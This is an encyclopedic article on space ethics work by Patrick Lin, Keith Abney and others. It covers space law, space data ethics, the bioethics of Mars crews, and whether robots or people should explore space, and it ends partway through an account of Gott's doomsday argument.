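# Space Ethics Research at Cal Poly's Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group

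## The group and how it came to study space

Space ethics is the branch of applied ethics about what people do beyond Earth: who may go and at what risk, who may own what they find there, what they owe to any life they meet, and how nations may fight in orbit. Most of these questions were hypothetical when philosophers first took them up, but private rockets, crowded orbits and plans to send crews to Mars have since made several of them practical. Patrick Lin and Keith Abney, two philosophers at California Polytechnic State University (Cal Poly), have written about them for years, Lin since 2006.

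Lin directs the university's Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group, which dates from 2007 and calls itself a non-partisan think tank. Abney is a senior fellow there. Members assess the risks of new technologies, design courses, publish, and brief policymakers and companies, often on security and defense. They all work on emerging-technology ethics, the study of a new technology's moral problems before the technology is widely used. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists a range of work by Abney: a 2009 attack on Michael Sandel's case against genetic enhancement, a chapter on the future of just war theory, several works on robots, and chapters on robots and war in space.

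*Early Detection Systems for Technology Ethics* (2021), an article in the magazine of Cal Poly's College of Liberal Arts, describes how the group's work on nanotechnology led to human enhancement, and then to robots, artificial intelligence, military technology, cyberwarfare and policing. It places outer space and the Arctic under "frontier ethics", the group's name for its work on norms and governance in places that technology is opening up. Many of these topics raise similar questions, so the group can reuse the same moral framework.

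Lin began working on space ethics before the group existed. Space Law Probe's *Got Space Ethics?* (2006), a post on a space-law blog, describes the talk he gave that May at the International Space Development Conference, "Space Ethics: Look Before Taking Another Leap for Mankind". He was then research director of the Nanoethics Group, which studied the social effects of nanotechnology. The journal *Astropolitics* published the paper that winter. The next entry on the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group's list of its space work is an introduction to astronaut bioethics from October 2014. The list omits some talks and book chapters, but given the long gap, Lin seems to have started with space, moved on to robots and soldiers, and returned to space eight years later with a framework he had built in between.

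### The 2006 paper

Lin thinks people should explore space, and he suspects nobody could stop them anyway. He argues that they should settle certain questions before they go, while the answers can still affect what happens.

Some of the concerns he listed were already familiar: pollution, accidents, weapons, and whether the money would do more good on Earth. In *Cosmic Questions*, a magazine adaptation of the talk, Lin (2006) pointed to the debris that satellites already had to avoid, the equipment left on the Moon, and the danger of accidents with nuclear power. He also expected nations to carry old conflicts into space, since they had so often turned new technologies into weapons.

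Lin gave more thought to property. Commerce in space needs some kind of ownership, since a company can't run a mine if anyone may walk in and dig. Any system of ownership has to start from an assumption about who owns space now. In a "positive community of ownership", everybody already holds an equal share. Suppose there are only eight people alive and eight other planets (Pluto was still classed as a planet when he gave the talk). Does each person get a planet, or an eighth of every planet? And how much must they set aside for people not yet born? In a "negative community of ownership", nobody owns anything yet, so there has to be some way to acquire property. Anyone who proposes a procedure for this must explain why it confers title when pointing at an asteroid and saying "that's mine", or roping off a piece of the Moon, does not. Lin left the choice open, though he noted that a pure free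 market takes little account of need or merit and that a mixed system might do better.

Lin argued that settlers would also need their own administration and enforcement agency, since Earth could not keep order in real time. He wondered how likely settlements would be to break away as independent states. He borrowed the "veil of ignorance" from the political philosopher John Rawls, under which people choose the rules without knowing who they will turn out to be, whether a poor American farmer or a wealthy German businessman. This screens out schemes that a launching nation would favor only because it is a launching nation. It helps less with Lin's question about future people, since someone must first decide whether to count them among the people choosing.

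Space Law Probe also quotes Lin on the reasons for going to space. He remarked playfully that if the Big Bang theory is right, humans have already covered the distance and would only be traveling back, which can hardly give anyone a right to Mars. More seriously, he argued that if humanity needs a "back-up planet" because it has ruined the first, moving will not help until people deal with whatever caused the ruin. This is a good argument if the disaster is war or pollution, which settlers would bring with them, but it has little force if the disaster is an asteroid strike.

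The blogger observed that Lin solved none of the issues he raised, and that some were legal rather than ethical. Both remarks are fair, but Lin's main claim was about timing. He used the Internet and the automobile as examples, suggesting that with more forethought there might have been fewer cybersquatters and less spam, and people could have tackled urban sprawl much sooner. It is hard to know how much sooner. The engineers who designed the early Internet had no market in domain names to regulate, and a rule written that early could easily have addressed the wrong problem.

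### The Outer Space Treaty

The magazine version of the talk treats space as a chance to "start over from scratch". The sheet was not quite blank. The Outer Space Treaty, the 1967 agreement that is still the main instrument of international space law, had already ruled on several of Lin's questions. Its first article, which the encyclopedia entry *Social Ethics* quotes, requires states to explore and use space "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries". Four others bear on settlement and war:

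- Article II forbids national appropriation. No state may make the Moon, a planet or any part of outer space its territory, whether by claiming sovereignty, by using the place or by occupying it.
- Article IV limits weapons and bases. States may not put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or station them elsewhere in space. On the Moon and other celestial bodies they may not build military bases, test weapons of any kind or hold maneuvers. The article leaves conventional weapons in orbit alone.
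- Article VI makes each state responsible for its nationals' activities in space, private companies included. The state must authorize those companies and keep supervising them.
- Article IX obliges states to avoid harmfully contaminating other worlds, and to avoid harming Earth's environment with material from them. It is the legal root of planetary protection, the measures against carrying Earth life to other worlds or alien life to Earth.

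Lin called space law vague, old and unenforceable in *A More Ethical Space*, a Cal Poly Magazine interview from his time as a government adviser. The treaties of the 1960s and 1970s do not cover debris or cyberattacks, and no authority can make the great powers comply. He also said that the ban on appropriation applies to countries but not companies.

That last complaint goes too far, because Article VI puts companies under the supervision of their own state. The weakness is in how states have carried this out. The National Space Council Users' Advisory Group's *Meeting Minutes* (2024) record an industry representative, Karina Drees, explaining the American position in December 2023. She said the treaty obliges the United States to authorize and supervise its companies, but Congress had given no agency specific authority to do so, and officials had approved a handful of missions case by case.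 Lin has a stronger point when he asks whether a company that mines an asteroid has appropriated it, because Article II does not settle that question.

Lin says ethics can be "the North Star" where law is unclear. He concedes that cultures disagree, even about liberty, and proposes starting from very general common ground such as peace, prosperity and the chance to flourish. Nearly everyone favors prosperity, but agreeing on that doesn't settle a dispute over who gets the ice.

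### The robot framework, tried on space

The group's work on robots produced a more specific tool. In *Robot Ethics*, Lin (2011) announced a paper with Abney and the roboticist George Bekey that sorted the problems of robotics into three categories: safety and errors, law and ethics, and social impact. A new machine may fail and hurt someone. It may also raise doubts about what people should be allowed to do with it and who is responsible for the result, and it may change the lives of people who never chose to use it.

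The three authors were writing about robots and did not claim that their headings apply to space, but the headings fit space problems better than one might expect. Debris belongs under safety and errors because when a dead satellite breaks up, its fragments threaten working ones. It also falls under law and ethics, since the fragments still belong to the satellite's owner and nobody may lawfully clear them away without permission. Social impact includes the dispute over companies that send human ashes to the Moon despite the objections of the Navajo Nation, to whom the Moon is sacred. Lin raises all of these problems in his interview but does not group them under the headings.

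Other questions from 2006 don't fit the headings well. The headings assume a society that already has courts, property and a government, like the one a robot enters. Settlers on Mars would have to establish these, so "law and ethics" there would include writing the law as well as applying it. The headings also have no natural place for the question of whether to go at all, or for alien life. *Social Ethics* asks what would follow if using a world's resources drove a very different form of life extinct, but "social" impact poorly describes harm to microbes that belong to no society.

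Abney has since written a chapter called "Outer Space as a New Frontier for Technology Ethics" for a handbook of the philosophy of technology. The Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group dates the chapter to January 2021, and the bookseller Lehmanns' listing of the handbook's contents names Abney as the chapter's only author.

### Space data ethics

Lin's *Space Data Ethics* (2023) examines step by step how the rules of data ethics apply to data from satellites, telescopes and probes. He wrote the fourteen-page white paper for the National Space Council Users' Advisory Group, a panel that advised the White House on space policy. Data ethics developed around personal information such as browsing histories and credit records. Lin's "space data" includes satellite imagery, astronomical observations, space weather, and navigation and communications data. Some of it concerns individuals, as when a satellite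 intercepts a suspect's calls, but most concerns larger things, such as water levels, forest fires or troop movements, because tracking a person by mobile phone is cheaper than by satellite.

On Earth, good practice is to collect only the data a stated purpose requires, since surplus data can leak. Scientists exploring the unknown can't say in advance what they will need, so Lin sees a plausible case for collecting too much. He accepts some limits, because extra data uses storage and energy, and because uncontacted tribes and people in refugee camps never agreed to be watched.

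Good practice is also to share as little data as possible. But sharing space data improves weather forecasts, crop yields and disaster relief, and a non-binding 1986 United Nations resolution encourages states to share what they observe from orbit. Open data also carries risks. Data about the Moon and asteroids could set off a rush for their resources before there are rules to govern it, and revealing the location of a newly found lost city could attract looters before the site is guarded.

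Privacy law in Europe and California gives people some control over data about them, but it is far from clear that a state, a tribe or a farmer has a similar right to make someone delete a satellite image. A country's law covers drones in its airspace but arguably not satellites overhead. If a state had the positions of its spy satellites deleted, collisions would also become more likely, because operators need to know where everything in orbit is.

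Much of this data is dual use, with both military and civilian uses. Weather predictions that help farmers can also help a general time an attack. Smoke tracking warns people about bad air, but it could also show an enemy where to start a fire outside the target country's borders. Lin extends the term to persecution and unfair dealing. A regime could find fleeing refugees with the same images that aid workers use to reach them. An energy company with analysts to read the data has an advantage when it bargains with a tribal nation over water. Software that mislabels a neighborhood as a slum could lead to its clearance.

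The harms are more convincing than the case for a new discipline. A scientist who hoards ocean temperature data doesn't break a rule against hoarding personal data, and Lin himself allows that ordinary frameworks may cover space data about individuals. Research ethics already deals with dual use, and open-data ethics with sharing. Privacy rules do miss harm to a group through data that identify nobody in it. The refugees are an example, though pictures from an aircraft could harm them in the same way. Orbit does make a difference to control, because the people in the picture have no law of their own that clearly applies to the camera.

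Lin offered all this as an argument for doing a study. He asked for a year of working meetings to produce a first list of principles. He guessed from the pace of AI ethics that a definitive list would take three to five years. He preferred the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, as a neutral host.

On December 1, 2023, the climate scientist Kate Marvel, who chaired the subcommittee behind the paper, presented the proposal to the National Space Council Users' Advisory Group, whose minutes list it as number 22 of thirty recommendations. The group's chair, General Lester Lyles, noted complaints that Academies studies take a long time and suggested holding a workshop first. Cal Poly (2024) later announced that the full group had "endorsed" the recommendation at that meeting, but the minutes record no vote on it, and the white paper's cover carries a notice not to take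 its content as a recommendation of the full group. The announcement and the notice can both be accurate, because a panel may back a one-sentence request without adopting the fourteen-page paper behind it.

There is no public sign that anyone did the study. NASA's *White Papers* page for the advisory group shows no follow-up. *Moving Toward a Resilient Earth Observations Data Ecosystem* (Wang, 2025) describes a National Academies workshop on Earth observation and data stewardship, held in December 2025. The workshop's subject was related to the ethical framework Lin wanted, but it was not the same. Others have taken up parts of the idea. The Carnegie Council (2024), an ethics institute in New York, used the white paper's account of space data in an article on AI and Earth observation. Northeastern University's *Space Ethics and Diplomacy* initiative, which counts Lin among its collaborators,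 plans guidance on collecting and using such data. As of December 2026, the university's *Ethics of Space Data* page listed one output, a 2023 paper about a telescope project.

### The program since 2022

Vice President Kamala Harris appointed Lin to the advisory group in December 2022. He told Cal Poly he was the first ethicist on the panel, where he served with executives from SpaceX, Blue Origin, Boeing and Lockheed Martin. He no longer holds the post, which Northeastern University lists among his previous affiliations. The panel, which made the recommendation on space data, no longer exists either. In August 2026, NASA's *Users' Advisory Group* page described its role "should the UAG be reestablished".

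In the same year as the appointment, the National Science Foundation gave the group $300,000 to study the cybersecurity of space systems. According to Cal Poly, it was the first project on that subject the agency had funded. The university announced it as a two-year project, but the group's own list dates it from 2022 to 2025. The project's main product was a 2024 report on space cyberattacks.

The Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group's public work on space dwindled at about the time the grant ended. As of March 2026, the group's newest piece on its space page was a February 2025 article about a hacked CubeSat, a type of small standardized satellite that Cal Poly helped invent. As of June 2026, its home page listed two talks on space cybersecurity in March 2025 and no later space events. The later events were about AI kitchens and robot cooks, with workshops at the Vatican in May 2025 and in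 Singapore a year later. Some invited talks and chapters may be missing from these pages, so the space work may have continued.

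## Crews bound for Mars: risk, consent, enhancement and contamination

A crew on its way to Mars could not be rescued and, for most of the trip, could not turn back. In October 2014, two private ventures were recruiting people for the journey. Mars One, a Dutch company, planned to land four settlers in about 2024, leave them there permanently and film them for reality television. Inspiration Mars, an American foundation, planned to fly a married couple around the planet and home again in 2018. Neither flew anyone. In *Introduction to Astronaut Bioethics*, a Slate article, Lin and Abney (2014) used the two ventures to argue that space companies should think about bioethics, the ethics of medicine and of research on people, before launching. They raised many more questions than they answered.

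### The lifeboat case

Suppose a ship is carrying a captain, a doctor, an engineer and a scientist to Mars, where a few settlers already live in a basic habitat. Five days before landing, micrometeorites pierce the hull and air begins to leak. Unless one person stops breathing at once, all four will suffocate. If they wait even a day, at most two can live.

These figures are consistent if the ship has between 15 and 16 person-days of usable oxygen. Four people would need 20 person-days to reach Mars, and three would need 15. If the four spend a day arguing, they use 4 person-days, which leaves less than the 12 that three people need for the last four days, so a second person must die. A real crew would probably try rest or sedation first, because everyone would live if it cut their oxygen use by a quarter. Lin and Abney assume that nothing like this will work.

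Drawing straws gives everyone the same three-in-four chance of surviving, takes a minute, and spares the crew from ranking one another. But the only person who can land the ship may draw the short straw, in which case all four would die.

Choosing by usefulness avoids that disaster and takes account of the people already on Mars, who may need a doctor or an engineer. But the ranking is mostly guesswork. The engineer matters more if the habitat breaks down and the doctor if someone falls ill, and nobody on the ship knows which will happen. The scientist would probably come last, although discovering alien life may be the reason for the trip. Lin and Abney also ask whether at least one man and one woman should survive so that the colony can have children. This is the least convincing kind of usefulness, since the colony already has settlers and can receive more.

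A captain might feel bound to volunteer to die, because people who command others owe them protection. If someone volunteers, the crew also doesn't have to kill a person who wants to live. But a captain who is the only pilot would abandon the others by dying first.

A sensible rule would combine these ideas by exempting anyone the landing depends on, asking for volunteers, and drawing lots among the rest. An American judge took a similar view in 1842 at the trial of Alexander Holmes, a sailor who had helped throw passengers out of an overloaded lifeboat. The judge thought the sailors needed to handle the boat should stay, and people in the same position should draw lots.

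Lin and Abney choose no rule, but they argue that the crew should agree on one in advance because panic clouds judgment. The harm caused by a day's delay in their own example supports this. Early agreement also lets everyone accept a lottery as a fair bargain, since nobody knows yet who will lose. A ranking by usefulness lacks this advantage because the scientist can immediately see her place in it.

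The loser may refuse despite the agreement, though, and the others would then have to kill someone who no longer consents. The law might not excuse them even if the loser did consent. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Health Standards for Long Duration and Exploration Spaceflight* (2014), a report NASA commissioned on the ethics of risk to crews, a victim's consent is not always a defense for the person who inflicts the injury.

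### Consent to a one-way trip

Lin and Abney ask whether anyone may recruit for a one-way trip to Mars, which they call "essentially a suicide mission". That description goes too far if the settlement works, since settlers might then be like emigrants who die of old age in a new country. Whether recruiting is acceptable depends on the odds of survival and on whether applicants know them. Lin and Abney also worry that recruiters would be exploiting people with an excessive taste for adventure. Such a taste doesn't make someone incapable of consent, or nobody could hire a test pilot. But a company that profits from it has a reason to play down the danger, so it matters which rules bind the company. Lin and Abney suggest that the rules for research on human subjects might apply, along with labor laws, which can protect even unpaid volunteers.

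Under research rules, consent is not enough. An ethics board must first find the risk acceptable, and only then may researchers ask for volunteers. The Institute of Medicine took a similar line with NASA, whose long missions were likely to exceed its own health limits. The committee considered three ways to let them fly:

- NASA could relax its limits for everyone. The committee called this ethically unacceptable if the only reason was to let the missions go ahead.
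- NASA could write a separate, looser set of limits for long missions. The committee saw no clear justification for asking those crews to bear more risk than other astronauts.
- NASA could grant exceptions, one mission at a time. The committee accepted this, but only in rare circumstances.

To qualify for an exception, a mission might have to promise exceptional social value, be urgent, spread its benefits widely and be better than the alternatives. Mars One would have had trouble showing urgency. Lin and Abney similarly argue that no clear and present danger, such as an approaching asteroid, justified so extreme an experiment.

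The committee based its advice on six principles: avoid harm, provide benefit, keep a favorable balance of risk and benefit, respect autonomy, be fair, and show fidelity. Of these, fidelity adds the most to the 2014 article. Unlike a research volunteer, an astronaut cannot withdraw consent after launch. The Institute of Medicine concluded that those who send astronauts owe them an equally lasting commitment, including lifetime health care.

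For settlers, care for life would also mean a lifetime supply of air, food and spare parts, which Mars One could not guarantee. BioEdge's *Mars Exploration Bioethics 101*, published in response within days of the article, quotes the engineering ethicist Karl Stephan, who asked what would happen if the company landed its first crew and then ran out of money. In January 2019, before anyone had left Earth, a Swiss court declared Mars One's commercial arm bankrupt. BioEdge thought the problems with such missions were obvious after a moment's reflection, yet reported that 200,000 people had applied. The committee's principles could not have protected the applicants, because the principles were advice to NASA and did not bind private companies.

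### Children, isolation and privacy

A mixed crew of fertile adults may conceive a child. Radiation might eventually make them infertile, but perhaps not soon enough to prevent a pregnancy. Nobody knows whether a fetus would develop normally in the low gravity of Mars, and Lin and Abney think it would be plainly unethical to find out by experimenting on people. Many settlement plans nevertheless assumed that people would have children there.

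A company that required its astronauts to be sterile would struggle to defend the policy under American employment law. In 1991 the Supreme Court ruled against a battery manufacturer that had kept fertile women out of jobs involving lead. The Institute of Medicine concluded from such cases that employers should make the work safer instead of excluding women. A company could avoid the charge of sex discrimination by requiring men to be sterilized as well, but it would still be demanding a permanent sacrifice in exchange for a job. The company's best reply is that a pregnant settler, unlike a pregnant factory worker, can't leave. Long-acting contraception would address most of that concern while demanding much less of the crew. The company would still need rules on abortion and sexual assault, which Lin and Abney raise but do not work out.

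Parents who had children on Mars would knowingly be choosing for them a life with a serious risk of deformity and no way to leave. This is a better objection than the children's lack of consent, since no child agrees to be born anywhere. It is also better than the claim that the parents harmed their children by settling there, which is hard to defend because if they had stayed on Earth, they would have had different children at different times. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Lin and Abney add that young apes raised in captivity become unusually fearful and less inclined to explore. Captive apes are a poor guide to children with families, but it is hard to imagine an ethics board approving a similar study on children.

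The adults would be nearly as confined. Each of Mars One's first settlers would have had three companions for the first two years and, if all went well, 23 after ten years. A radio signal between Mars and Earth takes about three minutes when the planets are nearest and about 22 when they are farthest apart. Lin and Abney put the shortest delay at about ten minutes, which is too high. Even at three minutes each way, a settler having a breakdown could not talk normally with a doctor on Earth. Tests on the space station and in mock habitats in the Arctic reveal little about how settlers would cope, since the people in them know they are going home.

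Mars One had also signed a deal with the television producer Endemol to film the training of 705 applicants. Children raised on the show could not consent to being filmed, as adults can. Lin and Abney compare them to the hero of the film *The Truman Show*, who grows up on a television set without knowing it. A crew would struggle to keep even its medical records private. The Institute of Medicine gives the example of a mission with two men on it, after which a report of two cases of prostate cancer would identify both men even without their names.

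### Choosing the crew

Inspiration Mars wanted an older married couple, partly to avoid a pregnancy and partly for the stability of the relationship. Lin and Abney doubted the second reason, given how couples quarrel in confined spaces. They also pointed out that labor law normally forbids recruiting by age, sex or sexual orientation. The law makes an exception for a "bona fide occupational qualification", a trait that the job requires, but the employer must be able to defend it. As a warning, they cited the American policy of keeping women out of combat roles, which ended in 2013 after the reasons for it proved weak.

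The foundation's rule would probably have failed this test, because two men or two women could not have conceived a child either, and many unmarried people get along well. The foundation never had to defend the rule because the mission never flew. Its founder, Dennis Tito, told Congress in late 2013 that the flight would need NASA's help, which did not come, and the foundation had no spacecraft by the planned launch date in January 2018.

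The exception is also narrower than Lin and Abney suggest. They ask about a healthy applicant whose family has a history of cancer or depression. Under the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, family history counts as genetic information, and US employers may not reject an applicant because of it, however relevant it may seem to the mission.

Radiation raises a similar problem for women, who have a higher risk of radiation-induced cancer. NASA's limits in 2014 therefore allowed them less exposure than men. The Institute of Medicine pointed out that if the limits kept women off the first missions, nobody would learn how such missions affect women, and that uncertainty could become a reason to keep them off later ones. It advised NASA to accept some differences in risk between groups for the sake of equal opportunity. It also thought that as knowledge of biological markers grew, virtually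 every candidate might turn out to be especially sensitive to radiation, bone loss or isolation.

### Enhancing astronauts

If no human body is suited to the trip, one response is to change it. In the 2014 article, Lin and Abney mention enhancing people to resist radiation, breathe thinner air, get by on little sleep or food, or think more clearly under stress. They note that enhancement already raises worries on Earth about safety, fairness, reversibility and unintended effects.

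Their chapter "Enhancing Astronauts" followed in 2015, in the collection *Commercial Space Exploration*. Galliott summarizes it there as an inquiry into how to account for uncertainty in enhancement, how to determine an acceptable level of risk, and who should decide. Distance makes uncertainty harder to account for. Drug developers on Earth start with low doses and watch one patient before treating the next, but the side effects of a treatment against cosmic radiation might appear only when the whole crew was months from a hospital.

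In *A case for the moral duty of specific human germline genetic engineering*, Szocik, MacKay and Mason (2024) argue that enhancement could be a duty. In their view, people who know of a danger and how to avert it are responsible for acting. Because the Sun will make Earth uninhabitable, they conclude that people have a duty to settle elsewhere and to make whatever genetic changes the settlers need. They favor germline editing, which descendants inherit, because a remote colony may lack the clinics to keep editing the cells of adults. One candidate is a protein from tardigrades, tiny animals that survive extreme conditions. Human cells that produce it resist radiation better. They would allow such editing only if it were safe, effective and well regulated, and they want the changes to be reversible.

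The Sun will not do this for a few billion years, so it is a weak reason to edit anyone's genes soon. The method also comes too late for the first crews. For a flight thirty years away, planners and parents would have to start now, choosing astronauts before they are born, and Szocik and colleagues accept that this is impossible today. They recognize that such children might feel forced to go, and hope that reversible changes would leave them freer. But undoing an edit in an adult would require some of the medical facilities that Szocik and colleagues expect a colony to lack.

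In *How going to space changes the debate about radical human enhancement*, Agar (2025) partly retracts his earlier opposition to radical enhancement. He accepts that it may be imprudent and immoral for people who stay on Earth but thinks settlers could not thrive in space without it. His case for enhancement therefore depends on the case for settling space. Someone who doubts that people need to settle space, or who would rather send robots, can treat the need for drastic enhancement as another reason not to send people.

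### Contamination in both directions

A crew would also carry trillions of microbes. Lin and Abney write that only one in ten cells in the body is human, a once-common estimate that is wrong. In 2016 Ron Sender, Shai Fuchs and Ron Milo estimated that a typical man has about 30 trillion human cells and 38 trillion bacteria, so a little under half of the cells are human. Lin and Abney worry that spaceflight could alter gut bacteria and cause disease in the colony, and that concern does not depend on the ratio.

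The same microbes are a problem for planetary protection. Forward contamination could harm any life on Mars and lead scientists to mistake microbes from Earth for Martian life. Engineers can clean a robot with alcohol and heat its parts to well over 100 degrees Celsius, but they can't sterilize an astronaut. In *Ethical Exploration and the Role of Planetary Protection in Disrupting Colonial Practices*, Tavares, Buckner and colleagues (2020) argue that microbes on other worlds deserve moral consideration beyond their value to science. They cite preliminary models in which contaminants released anywhere on the Martian surface spread across the whole planet.

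NASA changed its planetary protection rules in September 2026. The order, reproduced in *Planetary Protection Directive From NASA Administrator Isaacman* (Cowing, 2026), moves the agency away from detailed limits on how many microbes a spacecraft may carry. As a baseline, each mission must have no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing another world to Earth life that could survive and multiply there. Missions that search for life keep their existing requirements. NASA's planetary protection officer is to recommend further changes by December 2026.

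The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), which sets the international guidelines, is considering the same limit. *COSPAR Panel On Planetary Protection Endorses Proposed Update To The Mars Planetary Protection Policy* (Cowing, 2026) reports that on September 29 the panel endorsed the limit, counted over fifty years, as an alternative to the detailed rules. COSPAR's Bureau still had to approve it.

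According to NASA's directive, the limit of 1 in 10,000 was based on what dry-heat sterilization could achieve in the 1960s, not on a view about how much contamination would be acceptable. It applies to each mission separately, so a hundred missions at the limit would carry about a 1 percent chance of contamination in total. Some of a crew's microbes would almost certainly escape, so whether a crewed mission could meet the limit depends on whether those microbes can grow on Mars. If the models of global spread are right, strict rules for missions that look for life will not help much once other missions have contaminated the planet.

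The older planetary protection rules were affordable, at least for robotic missions. In the Hebrew article *Towards Crewed Missions*, Avi Blizovsky (2026) cites a European Space Agency estimate that planetary protection accounts for at most about 5 percent of the cost of the Rosalind Franklin rover's landing mission.

### The sick astronaut

Lin and Abney's last hard case is about back contamination. A sick astronaut on a private flight wants to come home, and they ask who has the authority to stop her and how anyone could know in time whether she is infected. They write that NASA has protocols for this, but that private companies have no legal obligation to follow them.

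Companies can ignore NASA's protocols, but they must obey the law of their own country. The Outer Space Treaty binds the states that have joined it, though Tavares and colleagues mistakenly called it non-binding in 2020. Those states must authorize and supervise their companies and avoid harmful contamination. Dutch law, for example, requires a license for space activities and lets the government attach conditions that protect the environment in outer space. Tavares and colleagues also wrote that the United States had no mechanism for regulating private activity after launch. An American company does need a license from the Federal Aviation Administration to launch and to bring a spacecraft back, and the agency can refuse if the return would endanger public health.

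A government could therefore write quarantine terms into a license before launch. It could draw on NASA's new guidance for robotic and crewed missions, which Cowing (2026) describes in *NASA Planetary Protection Handbook*. A license is much less useful once the astronaut is on her way home. Officials can forbid the landing and punish the company if it lands her anyway, but the company may well prefer a fine to letting her die.

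After she lands, federal health authorities in the United States can detain her only for a disease that the president has listed by executive order. No Martian disease is on the list, though a president could add one quickly. The state where she lands could also quarantine her under its own powers, which do not depend on the list. NASA had a rule for quarantining people exposed to other worlds, but it covered only NASA's missions. The agency adopted it on the day Apollo 11 launched and withdrew it in 1991.

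If a facility could contain whatever a returning astronaut carried, quarantine on Earth would protect the public and harm her far less than refusing to let her return. The flight home takes six months or more, long enough for many infections to cause symptoms, though a slow one might not. Refusing to let her land would be defensible only if there were good evidence of a dangerous infection that no facility could contain. She should learn before launch that she could be refused, while she can still decide not to go.

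## Robots or people: who should explore and settle space

Nearly all of these problems arise because people are on board. In his 2017 chapter "Robots and Space Ethics", Abney asked whether they need to be. The chapter appeared in *Robot Ethics 2.0*, a collection he edited with Lin and Ryan Jenkins. In the abstract on PhilPeople, which covers asteroid defense, tourism, terraforming and settlement, he questions the presumption that such work requires human astronauts. The philosopher John Danaher sets out the argument step by step in *Who Should Explore Space*, a 2019 post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions. Abney concludes that people should leave space exploration to robots, and may even be morally obliged to, unless the survival of the species depends on people going.

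### The case for robots

Robots need no air, food or water, and radiation harms them less than people. They do break, and several have crashed on Mars, but people don't mourn a probe as they mourned the crews of the two lost space shuttles. If people matter morally and robots don't, a crewed mission risks a far greater loss. It also costs more because the crew must be kept alive. Abney adds the medical and psychological risks to astronauts, though he notes that the studies are weak because so few people have flown in space.

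Abney disputes the argument that people do better science in space than robots. He says robots already gather most of our knowledge of space. He also thinks claims of human superiority usually rest on what robots can't do yet, and he expects robots to catch up.

Some people want to go to space for the sake of going. Abney suggests that they could pay their own way as tourists, because public money for crews would do more good elsewhere. They could also stay home and explore through a robot, using a virtual reality headset.

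Tourists could pay for their own trips, which would answer the objection to spending public money, but a tourist on Mars would shed as many microbes as a government astronaut. The objection also applies to robots, though less strongly, since the money for a rover could buy vaccines instead. To defend the rover, Abney has to argue that knowledge of other planets is valuable, and then how much more a crew could learn also matters.

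Danaher likes the idea of remote presence but doubts that it would work, because of the signal delay. A remote visitor to Mars who turned her head would wait at least six minutes to see the new view. He expects the result to be a largely passive simulator. A robot could scan a whole valley first so that she could wander through the recording without delay, but she would see only what the robot had already scanned.

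### Crawford's case for human explorers

The planetary scientist Ian Crawford has made the fullest case for sending people. In *Dispelling the myth of robotic efficiency*, Crawford (2012) points out that the Apollo 17 astronauts covered 35.7 kilometers of the Moon in three days, while the rover Opportunity took eight years to cover almost as much of Mars. The Apollo crews brought back 382 kilograms of samples from over 2,000 places, compared with the 0.32 kilograms that three Soviet robots brought back from three places.

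Steve Squyres, the lead scientist for Opportunity and its twin, Spirit, wrote that a person could do in under a minute most of what a rover does in a perfect Martian day. That day has about 1,480 minutes, so Crawford puts the ratio at roughly 1,500. Researchers at a crater in the Canadian Arctic compared a person in a spacesuit with a rover steered from California and reached a lower estimate, that people could be 10 to 100 times as productive per hour.

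Crawford argues that people are worth the expense because they exceed robots in efficiency by more than they exceed them in cost. But he measures efficiency per day, and rovers work for many more days. By his count, Apollo produced over a thousand times as many scientific papers per day on the surface as Spirit and Opportunity did. The astronauts spent a total of 12.5 days on the Moon, while the rovers had worked for 5,162 days by the end of 2011, about 410 times as long. If the daily ratio was a thousand, Apollo produced only about two and a half times as many papers overall. Apollo cost about $175 billion in 2011 dollars, and the two rovers cost just under $1 billion, not counting their later running costs.

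Crawford has a better argument about who pays. The United States went to the Moon for political reasons, and adding science cost only about $2.1 billion, or 1.2 percent of the total. If only that added cost is counted, Apollo did at least as well scientifically per dollar as the rovers. This is a good reason for scientists to take part once a government has decided to send a crew, but it can't justify the decision itself, which Abney disputes.

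Advances in AI since 2017 partly support Abney's prediction about robots. Machines have improved most at making decisions on the spot, which is the first human advantage Crawford lists. The Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, does most of its own driving. In December 2025 it followed two routes that an AI model had planned instead of engineers on Earth. A robot that can choose which rocks to study also loses less time to the signal delay, which Crawford saw as a barrier to steering robots beyond the Moon.

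Better software helps less with drilling, carrying and flying home. Crawford jokes that a brilliant rover the size of a matchbox would still get stuck behind a rock the size of an orange. Two Chinese robotic missions, in 2020 and 2024, returned a combined 3.7 kilograms or so of lunar material, more than ten times the Soviet total but only about 1 percent of Apollo's. Closing the gap will take bigger machines and rockets, but a crew needs those too, as well as life support.

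*Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) concedes that a robot might soon produce as much scientific value per hour as a person, at far lower cost. It argues instead for sending crews because they could speed up building and industry.

Crawford also has a cultural argument, which Danaher thinks Abney leaves unanswered. In *Avoiding Intellectual Stagnation*, Crawford (2015) addresses Francis Fukuyama's worry that a peaceful, united world would have no more art or philosophy. He argues that exploration, eventually by starship, would keep giving both new material. For example, philosophers could ask whether parents may raise children on a ship that will not arrive in their lifetimes, or whether colonies light-years apart could share a government. Crawford draws on John Locke's idea that people cannot imagine truly new things and have to discover them.

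Danaher replies that artists could draw on robotic missions, that the benefits are vague, and that giving philosophers new dilemmas is a poor reason to risk lives. Locke's idea also supports using robots more than Crawford allows, since a camera can deliver new observations too. New ways of living together, however, do require settlers. Umbrello and Wood (2023), in *Humans versus Robots in Space Exploration and Colonization*, take a middle position, with people leading certain voyages and robots assisting them.

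Crawford also asks what rights an intelligent probe would have. If robots ever became capable of suffering, Abney could no longer treat them as expendable.

### The Interstellar Doomsday Argument

Abney makes his exception for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's future. Robots could deflect asteroids and perhaps help repair the climate, but they might fail, and people living on another planet or on a starship could then survive. Abney thinks this may justify sending people, and doing so soon.

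His reason for haste is the "Interstellar Doomsday Argument", which adapts the delta t argument of the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. Gott published his method in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), but he had the idea much earlier, at the Berlin Wall. Caves recounts in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000) that Gott gave the Wall a 50 percent chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later.

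The method assumes that there is nothing special about the moment at which someone observes a thing. Call the thing's past *p* and its future *f*. The fraction of its life already over is *p* / (*p* + *f*), and at a random moment this fraction is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. There is then a 95 percent chance that it lies between 1/40 and 39/40:

- At 1/40, one part of the lifetime is over and 39 remain, so *f* = 39*p*.
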